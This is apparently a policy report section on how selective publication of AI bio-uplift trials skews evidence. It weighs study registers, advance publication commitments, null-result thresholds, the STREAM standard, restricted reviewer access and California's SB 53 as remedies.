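Anyone trying to interpret a study with unpublished results depends on whatever records the research team happened to leave. Funders can make better records a condition of a grant, companies can promise them, and governments can refuse to accept evidence without them. The possible rules differ mainly in how much they reveal, from only the fact that a study has begun to the participants' transcripts, which selected outsiders could read.

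Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, give some idea of how often such rules would matter. In July and August 2025 they interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies in fields that included biology, software and medicine. Of the 16 studies the interviews covered, nine had come out, four were under review, and three were unlikely ever to come out, for proprietary or security reasons. Six of the 16 were about biology, but the paper does not report whether any of those six were among the three unlikely to come out, or what those three found.

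The true share is probably higher than 19% (three of 16), because people with secret results are the least free to give interviews, and the researchers approached 53 people but only one of those who agreed to talk worked for an AI company. But the three studies may not have skewed the published evidence, since some of the 16 were still running and their teams may have chosen secrecy before they had results.

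### A register of studies begun

A register is a list in which teams must enter a study before its first participant starts. Each entry gives the sponsor, the type of task, the number of participants and the expected finishing date. The team later marks the study as reported, failed or abandoned. Readers can then count the studies whose results have not appeared, as the FDA's files made possible for antidepressant trials.

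A register stops a team from hiding that a study exists, but it doesn't make the team publish the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, warns that "pre-registration without outcome disclosure provides weak protection against selective reporting". It asks researchers to register publicly before they start, publish the full protocol and analysis plan, and explain every later departure from the plan.

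Those recommendations cover AI trials on any subject, but making a protocol public is riskier when the trial is about biological weapons, because it could show attackers which steps experts consider hardest. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, suggest that government AI safety institutes instead run a secure repository with restricted access. A team would deposit its protocol there, and independent reviewers would examine the methods before the team collected any data.

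If the whole entry is secret, however, only the officials with access can count the missing studies. AsPredicted, one of the registries that the 2026 guidelines recommend, already lets authors keep an entry private. A workable compromise would be a short public entry and a sealed protocol. Readers of the public entry might learn only that a named company is testing 60 people on a biology task and expects to finish in June, and which institute holds the protocol.

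Attackers can learn from even a short register entry that a company thinks a model is worth testing. Registering a trial like Active Site's, which advertised for participants, would add little to what was already public. But if a company is testing an unreleased model on its own premises, the entry could reveal both the model's existence and the company's concern about it. The company could leave out the model's name until release.

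The easiest way to cheat is to run trials in secret and register only when the results look favourable. Suppose a small trial has a 50% chance of a null result even though the model helps. A company that ran three such trials would have an 88% chance of at least one null result to publish. The company could also call a trial a "red-teaming exercise", a term for attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour from a model, or leave its registry entry marked "ongoing" for years.

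Officials can make cheating less rewarding by giving no credit to a null result from an unregistered trial, much as the FDA does with drug trials. The rule should cover any test that compares people with and without a model, whatever the company calls the test. The register should mark an entry as overdue once its end date passes.

### Promising to publish before the results are known

An *advance release commitment* is a promise, made before anyone knows the results, to publish the main result whatever it is. It addresses the main source of the suspected skew in published findings, because the team can no longer decide whether to publish based on what it found. Psychology journals do something similar when they accept papers before the data are collected.

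A promise to publish either way is enforceable only if it names the main outcome, a publication date and the people allowed to delay it. A funder can hold back the last payment until the result appears. Researchers who depend on a company for access to its models can write publishing rights into the contract, as one of the people interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended. Whether the company agrees depends on how much each side needs the other.

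The team should also write down what result it would consider alarming. Under STREAM, the reporting standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, companies should state what evidence would have overturned their conclusion about a model, and whether they recorded this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found no concrete conditions of this kind in any of them. These reports were among the most detailed available, but the companies wrote them before STREAM existed.

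An example from Reed and colleagues shows why a team must specify the outcome precisely in advance. OpenAI tested o3 on virology questions in which the model picked one correct answer. It scored 59%, the same as the older o1, which suggests no progress. When the test's makers had both models identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI probably wasn't hiding anything, since the test's makers had not yet published their recommended method. But a company that had promised only to publish "its virology score" could choose whichever version it preferred.

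#### What should count as a null

Two proposals from 2026 set different thresholds for calling a result positive rather than null. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a *p*-value below 0.005 for new claims that AI causes an effect, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the usual threshold of 0.05 and ask for 95% power, because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm.

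By the standard formula, a trial big enough to have 95% power at a significance threshold of 0.05 has only about 79% power at 0.005. It would miss a real effect of the planned size about one time in five instead of one in twenty, so the stricter threshold would produce more null results from the same evidence. The 2026 guidelines soften this by telling researchers to grade evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of sorting results into significant and non-significant. Headline writers may still report only whether a result was significant, so a commitment to publish should require the estimate and its interval as well.

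Both proposals also recommend *equivalence testing* for claims that an effect is absent or small. Before the study starts, the team chooses the smallest effect that would matter, and it may claim that uplift is negligible only if the data exclude an effect that large. Active Site's main result would have passed such a test with a limit of a fivefold gain in the success rate, but not with a limit of a twofold gain, because the 90% interval normally used for this test extends to about a 2.2-fold gain.

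Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect of concern. If 6.6% of the internet-only group succeed, as in Active Site's trial, about 56 people per group would give 95% power to detect a gain that large. Detecting a doubling would take about 530 per group, roughly seven times as many people as Active Site recruited. If costs rose in proportion, the trial would cost about $13 million instead of $1.9 million.

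A company that wanted reassuring results could exploit this without breaking any promise. It could set the limit at a fivefold increase in the success rate, run a small trial, publish on time and report no effect of concern, even though the model tripled the success rate. Funders and regulators therefore need a say in the limit before the trial begins.

#### Exceptions for dangerous results

Promising to publish creates a new risk, because a team might find an effect so large that the headline alone would encourage attackers. Most teams will want an exception for this case, but people will use it only for alarming results, which brings back some of the bias toward publishing reassuring ones.

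A limited exception would still be much better than the present arrangement. Suppose that, in the earlier worked example, teams publish every null result and three in four alarming ones. A reader who began at 50% and then saw three published nulls would be at 17%, close to the 13% that would be correct with no skew.

A fixed delay is safer than a veto. The team could wait 90 days before releasing any result, reassuring or alarming, and use that time to brief officials and the model's developer. Because the delay applies to every study, readers can't infer the result from it. The senior author who wrote about Active Site's trial for METR advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed, and to consider in advance which results would trigger their use. With safeguards ready, 90 days might be enough. The delay would help much less with a model that people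 have already downloaded.

### Publishing the headline result without the methods

A commitment to publish is useful only if the headline result has enough detail for readers to include the study in a count or an average. The result should include the number of people in each group, how each group scored, the uncertainty interval around the difference between groups, the participants' training and the time they had. The team can leave out the task materials, the transcripts and any account of which steps the model made easier.

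Companies often publish less than this, and sometimes leave out details that would not help an attacker, such as how long participants had to do the task. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained about trying to understand an uplift study from a company's model report: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

Meta's trial of Llama 3, which is not among the thirteen controlled trials counted, is an extreme example. Vaccaro and colleagues list it in a table of past studies as a comparison between groups planning chemical or biological attacks. They record the result as not significant but give no data or sample size. Including it would make the count eight reassuring trials to four alarming ones, but nobody can tell whether the trial could have detected an effect.

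Vaccaro and colleagues propose summarizing results by dividing the AI group's performance by the internet-only group's. If nobody in the internet-only group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a sign that the model has given people an ability they lacked. In a trial with ten people per group, a single success in the AI group and none in the other would produce an infinite ratio, though it could easily be luck. Publishing the counts alongside the ratio prevents readers from mistaking such a result for a new ability.

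#### What STREAM asks for

STREAM is the most developed standard for what a company should disclose about biological tests, although it covers only tests of models. It has 28 criteria, which McCaslin and colleagues revised after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and non-profits. A report should explain what threat a test represents, how the company built and scored it, which safeguards were active, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, how humans performed and how the company reached its conclusion. The report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

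A company may black out most of a sample question if readers can still see how complex the task is. It may withhold other sensitive details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party vouches for them in the report.

In one of the sample answers that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to show good practice, an imaginary company mentions 12 threat scenarios it can't describe because of information hazards. It says this testing confirmed that a higher risk rating "was not warranted". STREAM makes disclosed tests easier to judge, but readers still can't know whether the company would have reported these tests if they had supported a higher rating.

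STREAM's criteria also apply only to the tests that a report includes, so a company could drop a test without lowering its marks on the rest. The first version of STREAM deliberately leaves out uplift studies, offering only preliminary guidance on them in an appendix. The 2026 guidelines cover human trials but were not designed to handle secret information. Nobody has yet combined the two into a standard for human trials with dangerous results.

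#### The cryptography announcement

A company can announce an alarming finding without revealing its method, as Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI did on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement, the companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

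The public therefore learned of the findings and their direction, but very little about their size. Defenders could still act on this. The companies said the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, did not share the weaknesses, and they moved up their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

But the vagueness about size caused confusion. Three days earlier, three federal bodies had announced that there was no immediate and widespread threat, while one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information in a separate notice. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both may be right, since a threat can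 be serious without being immediate. An uplift team could avoid this confusion by agreeing on a scale with officials before the trial, so that everyone describes the same result in the same words.

Uplift results are harder to announce this way. Defenders can replace a weak cipher with an existing, stronger one, but a warning about biological uplift may lead only to stricter filters and closer screening of DNA orders. A company can also prove that it has broken a cipher by decrypting a test message, without revealing its method. There is no such simple proof of an uplift result, so outsiders have to examine the records to check one.

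The statement also did not fulfil any known promise to publish. The companies and the government decided what to say after they knew what the models had found. Outsiders can't tell how many similar findings the companies have withheld, or whether the companies would have announced a test that found no weaknesses.

### Giving vetted readers fuller access

Somebody outside the team needs to check the details that the public can't see. Otherwise reviewers will keep giving less weight to alarming studies because their authors withheld more. Paskov and colleagues report that experts favoured publishing a summary for everyone and sharing sensitive details only with a controlled group. One interviewee proposed advisory boards that include both scientists and specialists in the relevant danger, such as national security advisers for a bioterrorism study. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government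 institutes keep secure registries of results from all the companies, which could reveal a trend that no single company would notice.

Rules that make results appear either way mainly remove the penalty for being careful. They can also correct errors in either direction. A review of an alarming trial, like the recount of Active Site's DNA task, might show that the marking had been too generous.

Each additional reader could leak the material or have it stolen. A central registry would be an especially attractive target because it would hold every company's most worrying results. Reviewers could lower the risk by reading the records on the team's premises and taking no copies.

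The company can weaken the check by choosing a friendly reviewer, showing that person only part of the record, or using a confidentiality agreement to stop them from disagreeing publicly. It could do any of these and still say that "independent experts reviewed our methods." The reviewer's statement should therefore list which records the reviewer saw and which the company refused to show. The reviewer should also have the right to tell the public if the company's headline is wrong. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends also disclosing who had authority over the design, analysis and publication. Hong and colleagues disclosed this only in part for Active Site's trial.

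### What the law requires

Two sets of rules already oblige some AI companies to report on biological risk, though neither requires anyone to run an uplift study.

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the full version for five years. They send assessments of the risks from their internal use of models to a state emergency office and don't have to publish them.

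The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign it send full reports on their models' risks and safeguards to the EU's AI Office. They publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove details whose publication would weaken their safeguards or expose commercial secrets. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign.

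The Californian law comes closer to an advance release commitment, because the duty to publish applies whether the results are reassuring or alarming. But it covers only assessments that companies carry out under their own safety frameworks. A company can leave uplift trials out of its framework, and it may be able to satisfy the law by writing "below our threshold" in a summary, without giving a number. The law also places no duty on RAND, Active Site or a university laboratory. Funders are better placed than legislators to insist that those organizations publish their studies.

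### Before such rules exist

Until study registers and commitments to publish become normal, policymakers will keep hearing null results from people who have a stake in them. Some questions help to tell whether a study would have been published whatever it found, or was published because its result was null.

1. Did anyone outside the team know about the study before it had a result? If so, its null result deserves full weight for its size.
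2. What result would have changed your conclusion, and where did you write that down?
3. Who could have stopped publication, and had they seen the result when they decided?
4. How many other uplift studies have you finished, and how many have reported? A company that won't give even the number is asking the listener to trust its selection.

The answers will rarely reveal exactly how many results are missing, but an official can ask how many missing results would change the decision. Suppose three null results are public, each as strong as in the earlier example. The official started with a 50% probability that the model gives substantial uplift, and is considering two measures. Screening costs $5 million a year, and delaying the release of a downloadable model costs $40 million. Each would prevent an expected $100 million of harm if the model gives substantial uplift, and nothing otherwise.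 Screening is worthwhile if the probability of substantial uplift is above 5%, and the delay if it is above 40%. These figures are invented.

| Missing results | Probability of substantial uplift | Screening | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One null | 7% | Yes | No |
| None | 13% | Yes | No |
| One alarming | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Two alarming | 94% | Yes | Yes |

Screening is worth its cost in every row, so the official can go ahead without settling the argument about selective publication. The decision about the delay would change if a single alarming study were missing, which is quite possible. If unpublished studies were as common as in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, there would be about 0.7 of them for the three published, though nobody knows what the unpublished ones would show.

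If the official thinks there is a 30% chance that one alarming study is missing and a 70% chance that nothing is, the overall probability of substantial uplift is about 27%, which is too low to justify the delay. But finding out for certain would be worth up to $5.8 million a year, because 30% of the time it would lead the official to choose a delay worth $19 million more than it cost. The official could start by asking the few organisations that fund such trials to list the ones they have paid for, which would cost almost nothing. If they refused, the next best option would be a new trial with an advance commitment to release the results. A trial the size of Active Site's would cost about a third of that $5.8 million.
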